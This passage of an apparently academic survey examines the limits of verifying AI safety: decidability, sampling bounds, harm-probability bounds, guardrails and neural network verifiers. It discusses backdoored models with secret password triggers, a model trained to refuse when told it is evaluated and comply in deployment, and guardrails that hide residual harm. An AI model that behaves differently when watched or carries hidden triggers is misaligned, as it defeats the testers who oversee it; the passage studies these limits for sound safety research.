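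The other way is to add a filter that runs the judge on each output and replaces any rejected output with one the judge accepts. For example, a classifier should report a confidence between 0 and 1, but its network may produce 1.3. A final step that changes values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0 keeps the reported confidence in range, whatever the network does.

The filter works even if there are infinitely many possible inputs, because it examines only the outputs that occur. If the rule only forbids certain outputs, the system doesn't have to halt, because an output that never arrives can't break the rule. But the guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice.

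### Halting alone is not enough

Melo and colleagues also claim that making halting decidable makes alignment and other properties decidable. This is true if there are finitely many inputs, but Pérez-Acle gives a counterexample with infinitely many. For any machine M, there is a program that receives a number n, simulates M for n steps, and prints 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This program always stops, and it prints 1 for some n exactly when M eventually stops. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no checker can decide for every program of this kind whether it ever prints 1.

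An AI agent may never stop. A maximum output length ends each reply of a language model, but an agent can keep calling the model. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that covers the whole system, or a built-in parameter that eventually forces the model into a final state. They also suggest giving the agent a goal equal to its reward minus a penalty that grows until it exceeds any possible reward.

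The counter stops the agent whatever the model does, but the cost works only if the agent pursues the goal its developers gave it. Whether a trained system does so is the paper's original question.

Melo and colleagues recognise that a limit has to be small to be useful. They suggest something like 2<sup>80</sup> instead of 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>, the number of states of a million-bit memory. But checking 2<sup>80</sup> cases (about 10<sup>24</sup>) at a billion per second would still take 38 million years.

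### What a time budget buys

Ethereum, a blockchain on which users run small programs, limits the computation in each transaction. Pérez-Acle studies how such a limit affects a checker. He considers only the first T steps of a program, where T is the budget, and for the rule that a program must answer every input, he considers only the first N inputs. All three of his rules then become decidable, because a checker can run the program for T steps on each relevant input.

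A cleverer checker might hope to read the code and answer sooner. To show that this can't always work, he takes any checker that is always right about the safety rule and builds a program that does the following:

1. It runs the checker on its own code with the budget T.
2. If the checker answers "safe", it performs the forbidden operation.
3. If the checker answers "unsafe", it stops without performing it.

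If the checker answers early enough for the program to act within T steps, the answer is wrong. So an always-correct checker must run until the program has too few steps left to act. It can then correctly answer "safe", because the forbidden operation comes after step T and no longer counts.

More exactly, the checker needs at least a fixed fraction of T steps if one program can run another without much slowdown. So in the worst case, a perfect check before the program runs can't be much faster than running the program in a sandbox and blocking the forbidden operation. A tool that is much faster on every program must sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer.

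Pérez-Acle tried this construction on eight checkers with budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for its whole budget was always right. Each of the other seven was wrong every time about the program built to defeat it. These included one that ran the program for half the budget and one that searched the code for the forbidden operation.

The programs that defeat these checkers are short. The step limit appears in the code only as a number, so raising it from a thousand to a trillion adds about 30 bits. Checking time can therefore grow exponentially with program length.

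He applies the theorem to programs with m bits of memory by setting the budget to 2<sup>m</sup> steps, which is enough to settle whether such a program is safe. But this doesn't prove that checking these programs takes 2<sup>m</sup> steps, because the program that defeats the checker has to run the checker and may need more than m bits to do so. He proves that an always-correct checker for programs with m bits of memory itself needs at least about m bits. Melo and colleagues similarly argue, informally, that checking each computer takes a larger one, which then needs checking too.

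Whether a fast checker exists for programs with limited memory depends on whether P equals PSPACE, which is an open question. P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Gumbau Mezquita shows that checking a specification on a single finite system can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE. If P and PSPACE differ, some specifications therefore can't be checked in polynomial time. It doesn't follow that they need exponential time, as he concludes, because some running times, such as n<sup>log n</sup>, fall between polynomial and exponential.

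### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita also uses a theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot to argue that finite systems don't escape undecidability. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as ten computers and a list of which ones are connected. A first-order sentence describes the objects using words like "every", "some", "and" and "not", as in "every computer is connected to some other computer". A program can test a sentence on one finite structure by trying all the objects, but Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can decide, for every sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures.

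The proof turns a machine M into a sentence that describes a complete record of M's run, laid out as a grid with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. The sentence requires that the first row show M's starting position, that each row follow from the one before by M's rules, and that M have stopped in some row. A finite grid fits this description exactly when M stops. So "no such record exists" is true in all finite structures exactly when M never stops, and no procedure can confirm this for every M that never stops.

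Gumbau Mezquita uses this against Melo and his co-authors. He argues that an AI system that rewrites itself might end up in any finite configuration, so a guarantee has to cover all of them. But he accepts that the theorem doesn't prevent us from checking one known machine.

The obstacle also doesn't rule out checking every machine up to a known size, since there are only finitely many different ones. This weakens the argument from self-modification. A program that rewrites itself on a computer with m bits of memory can only become another program that fits in those m bits. One enormous but finite check covers everything it could become, unless it can acquire more memory or copy itself to other computers.

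Even a guarantee that covers machines of every size can be easy to prove. For example, a filter that removes digits from a product's output works however much memory the product has. But Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a general tool that could take any first-order specification and decide whether it holds at every finite size. Such a tool would help, for example, engineers who design rules for any number of interacting agents.

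### How many inputs does a language model have?

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and accepts inputs of up to 1,000 tokens. The number of inputs with exactly 1,000 tokens is

50,000<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 10<sup>4,699</sup>.

All the shorter inputs together add only 0.002% to the count. By comparison, Gumbau Mezquita puts the number of chess positions at about 10<sup>44</sup>. If each of the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe tested a billion billion inputs per second for twice the age of the universe, together they would test about 10<sup>116</sup>. The number of possible inputs stays below 2<sup>80</sup> only if the model accepts no more than five tokens.

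This rules out testing every input, but a proof can cover them all at once. For example, we can prove that a program that prints the length of its input never prints a negative number without running 10<sup>4,699</sup> tests. For a trained network, how hard a proof is depends on the network's structure and on the property.

### When is a language model a finite table?

*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (Buono, 2026) represents a language model as a table. The model's weights are fixed, it can read at most L tokens, and it always chooses the most probable next token. Each text with fewer than L tokens therefore has one rule, which adds the next token. With two possible tokens and L = 3, there are seven such texts, including the empty one, so the table has seven rules. A real model's table would be too large to write out, but its weights store the table compactly.

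Suppose agent software calls such a model repeatedly but keeps only the last 1,000 tokens. Without new input, the agent must eventually either stop or return to a text it has already processed, after which it repeats itself forever. Melo and colleagues suggest that putting a model in an outer loop can make halting undecidable, but this requires the system to have unlimited memory as well.

An external file with no size limit can provide this memory. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, consists of a finite table and an unlimited tape. At each step it reads one symbol, looks up what to do in the table, writes a symbol and moves one place along the tape. A language model that reads and writes a file in this way only has to reproduce the table correctly. Some tables with a few dozen entries are enough to run any program, so even a model with a short context window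 can reproduce one. No checker can then decide for every starting file whether the system will stop, even if the model never changes, because the file may contain any program.

A tool that runs arbitrary code has the same effect, since the model only needs to submit a program. Franco and Gershenson define agents with such a tool and prove that, for these agents, no algorithm can predict every dangerous request.

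A real file has a maximum size, which makes the system finite again. But a one-megabyte file can hold any of about 10<sup>2,400,000</sup> different contents, far more than the number of inputs to the model in the example.

### Does the rewriting description add anything?

Buono uses the table to apply a theorem, similar to Gödel's, about rewriting systems, which consist of finitely many rules for replacing one expression with another. He argues that any such system that is consistent and expressive enough can't derive a certain true statement about its own limits. In his example, two rules suffice to add any two whole numbers, but neither rule applies to a + b when a and b are unspecified symbols. The system therefore can't turn a + b into b + a.

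The finitely many adding rules apply to infinitely many expressions, whereas a language model's table covers only finitely many texts. The argument needs a system that can represent arithmetic, and finitely many texts aren't enough to name every whole number. No model with a fixed window and no external memory is expressive enough for Buono's theorem, and Buono concedes that practical language models probably aren't either.

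He also assumes that a program can always decide what a rewriting system can derive, because it can list all the derivations. But if the list never ends, the program can only confirm that a derivation exists and can't rule one out by listing.

Buono combines the language model with a proof checker to avoid the problem of expressiveness. But if the checker handles arithmetic proofs of any length, Gödel's theorem already applies to its proof system without the language model. The rewriting description therefore supports no new conclusion about language models. Even if the theorem applied to a language model, it would only show that the model can't derive a particular statement about itself, which has no bearing on whether its replies are harmful.

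### Decidable, feasible, and feasible by design

A decidable safety question is feasible only if a program can answer it for every system in the class with the available time and memory. A developer who can choose which systems to build needs a feasible check only for the ones they choose.

The size of a finite system matters less if someone can list its states. Pérez-Acle correctly classified all 2,744 possible models with three states by tracing how each state leads to the next. This method is fast once the states are listed, but a program with only 100 bits of memory has about 10<sup>30</sup> states, which is too many to list.

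A developer can instead require a form that is easy to check, but this may exclude some compliant models, and how many depends on the rule. Among these small models, those that always answer are exactly those without loops, so banning loops excludes no compliant model. For confidentiality, requiring a model to publish nothing admits only 35.3% of the compliant models with three states and 10.9% of those with five.

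In a chat product, the parts that are easy to check are usually in the ordinary software around the network, such as a token limit, a counter or a digit filter. A rule against harmful advice would still need some way to judge whether advice is harmful.

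## What can be proved from observed inputs and outputs alone?

A black-box tester can't try every possible input to a chat model, but a random sample is enough to prove a limit on how often the model fails. The proof doesn't depend on how the system works, so it applies to everything that fits Suzuki and Wang's definition, and equally to machines that aren't AI, such as vending machines.

### No failures in m trials

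Suppose a system fails on a random input with probability p, and a tester draws m inputs independently. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)<sup>m</sup>, which is at most e<sup>−pm</sup>. If p is 3/m or more, this chance is at most e<sup>−3</sup>, or about 5%. So a tester who sees no failures can conclude with 95% confidence that p is below 3/m. For example, if 3,000 inputs produce no failures, the tester can conclude with that confidence that p is below one in a thousand.

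The 95% describes the method, not the particular system. If many testers each ran m trials on systems with a failure rate of 3/m or more, at most about one in twenty would see no failures and wrongly conclude that the rate was below 3/m. A test with a few failures still gives a bound, but a higher one. At the same confidence, the bound is about 4.7/m after one failure in m trials and about 6.3/m after two.

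The same formula gives the number of trials needed to find a rare failure. If one input in a million triggers the failure, a tester needs about three million trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 1,000 trials, the chance is only about 0.1%. Yet a product that answers a billion prompts a day would fail about a thousand times a day.

The trials must be independent draws from the inputs the guarantee is meant to cover. Sending the same prompt 3,000 times gives a bound for that prompt only. If developers fix every failure they find and rerun the same test until it finds no failures, they have fitted the system to the test inputs and need a new sample.

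The chance of finding a failure depends on the distribution of test inputs. The toy program Trap, for example, prints the forbidden 0 only when its input is 10. If all numbers from 1 to 10 are equally likely, 29 trials have a 95% chance of exposing it. If the tester draws only from 1 to 9, the failure will never appear, however many trials are run. The bound of 3/m is still correct in that case, but it applies only to inputs drawn from 1 to 9.

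### Two models that look the same

Srivastava proves a limit on testing with a pair of models like Echo and Trap. One model is always safe. The other behaves identically except on certain trigger inputs, which have probability ε in testing and at least δ in use. L is how much more harm the second model does, on average, on a trigger than on other inputs. If every trigger causes a harmful reply and nothing else does, L is 1.

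A tester who draws m inputs at random misses the trigger with probability (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>. In that case the two models produce the same results, so the tester has to give them the same risk estimate. But their true risks differ by at least δL, so the estimate must be wrong for at least one of them. Srivastava proves that for one of the two models the average error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>.

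Suppose the trigger makes up one test input in a million but a tenth of the inputs in use, and L is 1. With 100,000 trials, the tester misses the trigger about 90% of the time. The two models' true risks are 0 and 10%, and the formula gives an average error of at least 2.3 percentage points. A more careful version of the argument raises this lower bound to 4.5 points, because the errors for the two models add up to at least 10 points whenever the trigger doesn't appear.

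Better statistical methods can't reduce this error, because the data contain nothing to analyse. The tester needs either many more trials or test inputs that resemble those the system receives in use.

### Testers who choose their questions

Srivastava defeats adaptive testers, such as people who try to provoke a chat model into breaking its rules, by scattering the triggers at random over all inputs. Each new question then has the same probability ε of hitting a trigger, whatever the earlier answers were. The chance of any hit in m questions is therefore at most mε, and the average error in the worst case is at least (εL/4)(1 − mε).

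This bound is much weaker than the one for random testing because it depends on ε instead of δ. Randomly scattered triggers are on average just as rare in use as in testing, so missing them causes little error. For a tester with 1,000 questions, the bound is largest when ε is 1 in 2,000, where it guarantees an error of only about 0.006 percentage points.

The error can be much larger if a user knows the trigger and the tester doesn't. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a random 12-letter password. There are about 95 million billion such passwords, so a tester who tries a billion of them has about one chance in 95 million of finding the right one. An attacker who knows the password can make the model misbehave every time.

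Srivastava proves a cryptographic version of this, in which every input in use is a trigger but no tester with realistic computing power can tell the unsafe model from the safe one noticeably better than by guessing. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to calculate but hard to reverse without a secret key. It also assumes that the tester can't calculate the function the model uses to recognise triggers, since otherwise the tester could easily construct a trigger. Other results in cryptography suggest that an external filter with much less computing power than the model can't always separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

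### Does looking inside the model help?

Srivastava contrasts these limits with a white-box method, which uses a probe that reads the model's internal values and reports whether a trigger is active. The probe's quality γ is the share of triggers it detects plus the share of other inputs it correctly passes, minus 1. A perfect probe has a γ of 1, and random guessing has a γ of 0. To estimate the risk in use to within r, with a probability of at most η of missing that target, the theorem requires

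(18/(γ<sup>2</sup>r<sup>2</sup>)) ln(12/η)

samples from real use and the same number from testing. If the probe is right about 90% of triggers and 90% of other inputs, γ is 0.8. Estimating the risk to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence then takes about 62,000 samples of each kind.

However, a black-box tester with samples from real use could run the model on them and record how often it causes harm. By a standard inequality, about 740 samples are enough for the same accuracy. The advantage in the theorem therefore comes from access to real inputs, not from the probe. The proof also treats every test sample as if it helped measure the harm done on triggers, although very few test samples are triggers when triggers are rare.

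A probe could still be valuable if it revealed a trigger mechanism before anyone had activated it, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

### Different aims, same behaviour

A hidden trigger may be an accident of training, or it may reflect an aim that the system pursues only when nobody is testing it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks when tests can distinguish possible aims. Here, an aim is whatever determines how a system responds to every possible history of messages and replies. Two aims are indistinguishable under a test exactly when they give every possible record of the test the same probability. No analysis of the records can then tell the aims apart, and repeating the test doesn't help.

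Santos-Grueiro's theorem makes three assumptions. The test covers only finitely many histories, the system may react to signs that a test is under way, and two different aims lead to the same behaviour in every tested history but to different behaviour in at least one untested history. The conclusion follows almost immediately from the third assumption alone. If two systems give each reply the same probability at every step of the test, they also give the whole record the same probability. The theorem therefore adds little to the third assumption, and whether it matters in practice depends on whether a real system satisfies that assumption. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional and doesn't claim that behavioural tests are useless.

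He illustrates it with simulated agents that cross a 10-by-10 grid containing deadly lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in the test layouts, but only half the time in use. One agent always avoids the lava, and another avoids it only when it detects enough guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Each agent made 100,000 attempts in each setting.

| Agent | Failures in testing | Failures in use |
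|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful only near guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

If the attempts are independent, the second agent's eight failures in testing give a 95% bound of about 0.014% on its failure rate. This bound is correct for layouts with guardrails, but the agent fails more than 3,000 times as often in use.

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output the label "refuse" when its system prompt announced an evaluation and "comply" when it announced deployment. The model chose the correct label for every new prompt. This shows that such a switch is easy to train into a model, but not that models develop one by themselves. The switch depended heavily on the exact wording of the announcement. In 2,880 trials with reworded announcements, the model gave no valid label two thirds of the time and answered "comply" only once.

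A more encouraging result in the same paper limits how much a system's behaviour can change between testing and use. The less information the system has about which situation it is in, the smaller the possible change. Santos-Grueiro uses a technical measure of this information, but the limit can be put more simply. Suppose testing and use are equally likely, and nobody who saw everything the system sees could guess correctly which it was more than 55% of the time. The probability of any behaviour then differs by at most 10 percentage points between the two.

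This is a reason to make tests as realistic as possible, but it is a weak guarantee for rare failures. If a failure has a probability of one in a million in testing, ensuring that it stays below two in a million in use requires that the best guess be right no more than 50.00005% of the time.

### How likely is a harmful reply to one prompt?

A chat model's replies to the same prompt can vary, so one can also ask how often a single prompt leads to a harmful reply. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate upper and lower bounds on this probability. They assume that a judge, which can be a word list, another model or a person, labels each text as harmful or harmless. Once the judge labels the beginning of a reply as harmful, the whole reply must count as harmful, whatever comes next.

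Sampling replies gives the upper bound, much as in the 3/m rule, but it gives a lower bound of zero if none of the samples is harmful. To get a better lower bound, an algorithm searches the tree of possible replies, in which each branch adds one token. Whenever the judge labels a partial reply as harmful, the algorithm adds that partial reply's probability to a running total and stops exploring that branch.

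The total can't exceed the true probability of harm, because it contains only harmful branches and counts none of them twice. In the greeting program, a search for the forbidden word "hey" finds one branch with probability 1/4, so the probability of harm is at least 1/4. Unlike the bounds from sampling, this lower bound is certain if we accept the judge's verdicts.

The search favours partial replies that are likely and whose internal values resemble those of known harmful replies. If this resemblance is misleading, the search finds less harm, but the bound remains true. The method requires the model's token probabilities and internal values, so a tester who sees only the replies can't use it.

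Nazeri and colleagues tested four prompts at several temperatures, with a budget of 1,000 tokens per test and replies of up to 128 tokens. Sampling produced no harmful replies in any test.

| Test | Upper bounds (95% confidence) | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, prompt 1 | 25% to 28% | 3 × 10<sup>−14</sup> |
| Llama 3.2 3B, prompt 2 | 3.8% to 5.2% | 6 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Llama 3.2 3B, prompt 3 | 9.2% to 9.4% | 4 × 10<sup>−8</sup> |
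| Llama 3.2 3B, prompt 4 | 8.6% to 11.9% | 1.3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |

The upper bounds are high because 1,000 tokens are enough for very few replies. A bound of 26% corresponds to only about 12 replies. The upper and lower bounds are also far apart. For prompt 2 at one setting, the true probability could be anywhere from about one in 1.7 million to one in 20.

A lower bound on the rate of harmful replies can prove that a model isn't perfectly safe, but it can't prove that the model is safe enough, because the true rate may be far higher. At the lower bound for Phi-4, a billion people sending the prompt every day would together get about one harmful reply every 90 years.

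These numbers also depend on a crude judge. In three of the four experiments, a reply counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, so the results bound how often those terms appear. For prompt 3, some of the "harmful" replies that the search found name a common network tool while warning the user that break-ins are illegal. Detailed instructions for a crime would count as harmless if they avoided the listed terms.

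*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare harmful replies with fewer samples. The method samples from an altered model that gives harmful replies more often, then corrects for the alteration. If the altered model gives a certain reply with probability 1/100 and the original gives it with probability 1/1,000,000, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000 of a reply. The method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Ordinary sampling would need about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply.

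Nazeri and colleagues point out, however, that such estimates are not guaranteed to be accurate. An estimate can be much too low if the original model gives a kind of harmful reply that the altered model rarely gives.

### When the judge is also the filter

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) bounds the risk of a product that combines a language model with a guardrail, a second model that scores text for safety. The product writes each reply one claim at a time. If the guardrail scores the latest claim as too risky, the product deletes it and tries again. If this keeps happening, the product disturbs the language model's internal values to get a different continuation.

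They define the risk of a reply as 1 minus the probability that the guardrail assigns to "safe". They measure the average risk on N calibration samples, derive an upper bound from each of two standard inequalities, and keep the smaller bound. If the measured risk is zero, the bound at 95% confidence is again about 3/N.

The proof limits only the average risk across replies, although the theorem's wording suggests a limit on the risk of each reply. Suppose one reply in ten has a risk of 1 and the others have a risk of 0. With enough calibration samples, the bound comes close to 10%, but 10% of replies exceed it, when the wording would allow only 5%.

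Kang and colleagues also let a developer test several settings of the product and keep those that meet a target. Each setting adds another chance for a bound to be wrong, so they divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the settings. With ten settings and no measured risk, the bound for each rises from 3/N to about 5.3/N.

The paper's experiments tested two Llama models on two collections of harmful requests, with added text designed to break the models' safety training. The paper's product had the lowest measured risk of the six methods compared, and every setting certified for an average risk of 10% stayed below that level. It took about 7 seconds per reply, or less than 5 with stored intermediate results. Generating ten replies and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds. The paper does not report the number of calibration samples or the confidence level, so readers can't recalculate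 the bounds.

Contrary to another of their theorems, rewriting risky claims does not always give the same distribution of replies as discarding every risky reply and starting again. Suppose half of all replies begin with A and half with B, and those that begin with A are always safe, but only a tenth of those that begin with B are. If the product discards whole replies, 10 out of 11 of the replies it keeps begin with A, compared with half if it rewrites only the last claim. The mistake doesn't affect the risk bound, because that bound requires only samples of what the product writes, not a correct theory of how it writes them.

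More seriously, their framework uses the same guardrail to filter replies and to measure the remaining risk. Suppose 5% of a model's replies are harmful, and the guardrail catches 90% of these and never rejects a harmless reply. After filtering, about 0.5% of replies are still harmful, and the guardrail classifies them all as safe. With 3,000 samples, the measured risk is therefore zero and the bound is 0.1%, a fifth of the true rate. More samples would lower the bound further without making the product safer.

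Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends heavily on the quality of the guardrail. To address this, a different judge, ideally a person, could label a random sample of the filtered replies. The 3/m rule then applies to harm as that judge sees it.

### From the tested distribution to new conditions

Even with a perfect judge, these guarantees apply only to the distribution from which the tester drew the inputs. Extending a bound to new conditions requires a limit on how much they differ from the test conditions. Srivastava uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of inputs. If this distance is 1%, the failure rate in use is at most 1 percentage point higher than in testing. Three thousand trials without a failure then give a bound of 1.1%, and three million give a bound of 1.0001%. After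 the first few thousand trials, finding out what users send is more useful than running more tests.

A different assumption makes extra trials more valuable. If no input is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in testing, so m trials without a failure give a bound of 30/m. Both assumptions are about the users, so nobody can verify them by testing the system.

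A developer can avoid most of the problem by sampling real conversations after release. The bound then covers what users sent during that period, but not what they send the following month, when thousands of people may copy a newly discovered prompt that defeats the model's safety training. Kang and colleagues list such new attacks among the things that could invalidate their guarantee.

A guarantee against an attacker who picks the prompts has to hold for every input. Some methods, such as randomised smoothing, can prove a guarantee for all inputs close to a tested one by querying the system many times. Randomised smoothing averages the system's answers over random changes to the input. But the guarantee covers only the new system that this averaging produces. If the original system could be any function, passing a test on some inputs proves nothing about its output on an untested one.

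## What does knowing the weights and structure add?

A network's weights determine its output for every input, so someone who knows them can sometimes rule out unexpected outputs on untested inputs. A proof from the weights doesn't depend on which inputs were sampled or what users send, but it covers only the network with those weights.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, define a neural network as a sequence of layers, in which each layer depends on the one before:

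v<sub>i</sub> = relu(W<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i−1</sub> + b<sub>i</sub>).

Here v<sub>i</sub> is the list of numbers in layer i, W<sub>i</sub> is a table of weights and b<sub>i</sub> is a list of constants. The function relu replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. The first layer is the input and the last is the output.

Everything in this formula except relu is linear: it only multiplies variables by constants and adds. A relu is "on" if its input is positive and "off" otherwise. Once we fix which relus are on, the whole network becomes one linear function, and standard methods can quickly find its largest value over any region with flat sides. There are only finitely many on/off patterns, so a finite calculation can cover all of the infinitely many inputs.

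### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, each between 0 and 1. Its output is

relu(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>) + relu(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 1).

The simplest way to bound the output is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the smallest and largest possible value of each quantity. Both x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 1 lie between −1 and 1, so each relu gives a number between 0 and 1, and the output is at most 2. This bound is correct but higher than necessary, because the two relus can't both equal 1. The left one reaches 1 only when x<sub>1</sub> = 1 and x<sub>2</sub> = 0, and the right one only when both inputs are 1.

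Splitting into cases gives the exact answer:

| Left relu | Right relu | Output | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2x<sub>1</sub> − 1 | 1 |
| on | off | x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> | 1 |
| off | on | x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 1 | 1 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is therefore 1. The specification "never above 1.5" holds, but interval arithmetic can't prove it.

There is also a method between these two. If z is between −1 and 1, relu(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2, a straight line that touches relu at both ends. Using this line for both relus, the output is at most

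(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> + 1)/2 + (x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>)/2 = x<sub>1</sub> + 1/2,

which is at most 1.5. The x<sub>2</sub> terms cancel, and interval arithmetic misses this because it forgets that both relus share the same inputs. The method is called bound propagation, since in a deeper network it passes such lines from layer to layer. It proves "never above 1.5" without any cases, but it can't prove "never above 1.2".

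Modern tools combine the two methods and split only where the lines are too loose. To prove "never above 1.2", a tool could first split on the left relu. If that relu is off, the line for the right relu gives a maximum of 1, which proves this case. If it is on, the bound is still 1.5, so the tool splits on the right relu too. The tool therefore checks three cases instead of four. In a large network, it may never need to check most of the possible cases.

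### Exact verification and its worst case

A network with n relus has up to 2<sup>n</sup> on/off patterns. Katz and colleagues' program, also called Reluplex, avoids listing them all. It searches for an input that violates the specification by adjusting the network's values, and it temporarily allows a relu's output not to match its input. It splits a relu into separate on and off cases only after correcting it several times. If the search rules out every possibility, no input violates the specification.

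Reluplex was tested on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 relus. It receives five numbers, such as the distance to another aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible instructions, such as "strong left" and "clear of conflict". One property limits the "clear of conflict" score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this property for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. In total, the 41 proofs took about four and a half days and 1.5 million splits, whereas the relus in a single network have up to 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, on/off patterns.

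No known method is fast for every network. Katz and colleagues prove this kind of verification NP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, this condition becomes

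1 − relu(1 − a − b − (1 − c)),

which is 0 if all three options fail and 1 otherwise. If the network adds up n such terms, its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. Extra relus rule out inputs well away from 0 and 1. A fast verifier for all networks would thus solve every such puzzle quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

This result is about a general checker, so it doesn't show that any particular trained network is hard to verify, or even that most puzzles are. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools solved all 100 networks in a test set made from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables.

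### What verifiers can do in 2026

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported 8 teams and 16 regular benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The competition has since grown to 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks. Each task consists of a network, a range of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. A tool scores 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

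The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation with case splitting on a graphics processor, and adjusts the slopes of its lines to tighten the bounds. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular tasks, or 94%. Almost a third of these tasks involve one benchmark of very small networks, so results for individual benchmarks are more informative:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
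|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

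The ACAS Xu tasks include the properties on which Reluplex ran out of time in 2017. Three tools have now solved all of them within 116 seconds per task.

The percentages don't measure how many ordinary images a tool can handle, because for CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers, the people who proposed the benchmarks removed cases that a basic method could already prove. Size alone doesn't determine difficulty either. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but in some of its tasks only a single pixel changes, which probably leaves most ReLUs in the same state.

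A tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 transformer tasks. This is weak evidence because the organisers count a "holds" answer as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample, and this benchmark leaves out nearly all cases with known counterexamples. A tool that always answered "holds" would have scored just as well. The organisers also marked 10 of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as wrong, and they marked one of the winner's answers as wrong.

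The runner-up, vibecheck, solved 3,108 tasks with no recorded errors. Its developers made it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Whoever or whatever writes a verifier, users need some reason to trust it. Ladner and colleagues want to require tools to produce a certificate with each "holds" answer, as they already do for counterexamples. A small, carefully written program could then check the certificate. (That program would still have to deal with rounding, because most verifiers reason about exact numbers.)

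### Why transformers are harder

Language models are transformers, which use attention to decide how strongly each token influences the others. To calculate attention, a transformer multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the input. Bounds on such products easily become loose. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, then so is 1 − x, and interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1 for x(1 − x), although the true maximum is 1/4.

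Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, explain that loose bounds lead to frequent false alarms, where a tool fails to prove a true property. They extend two standard methods to tighten the bounds, and test the extended methods on models that classify the sentiment of text.

Attention also uses exponentials and division, which no finite set of linear cases captures exactly. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) therefore uses exact verification only for a toy ReLU network, and bound propagation for a standard transformer. The paper is about guaranteeing that an edit to a network removes one skill and preserves others. For each claim, it reports the largest input change for which the claim is proved and the size at which an attack succeeds. The true limit lies between the two, so a large gap means that the proof method,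 the attack or both are weak.

Some questions about attention can be answered without the difficult operations. For example, one can find which token receives the most attention by comparing the scores before the exponentials, because exponentials don't change their order. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses this to prove statements about BERT-tiny, a small language model, and tests the method on three sets of five paraphrases. Two attention heads (separate attention units) looked the same when the allowed inputs were everything within a small distance of a sentence, but a region shaped to fit the paraphrases revealed a difference. The choice of input set can therefore matter as much as the precision of the bounds.

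### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can also prove that small changes to an input don't affect its classification, and it doesn't need the weights. It turns any classifier f whose inputs are lists of numbers into a smoothed classifier g. To classify an input, g runs f on many copies of it, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ.

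Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that g's answer stays the same for every change to the input smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>B</sub>)).

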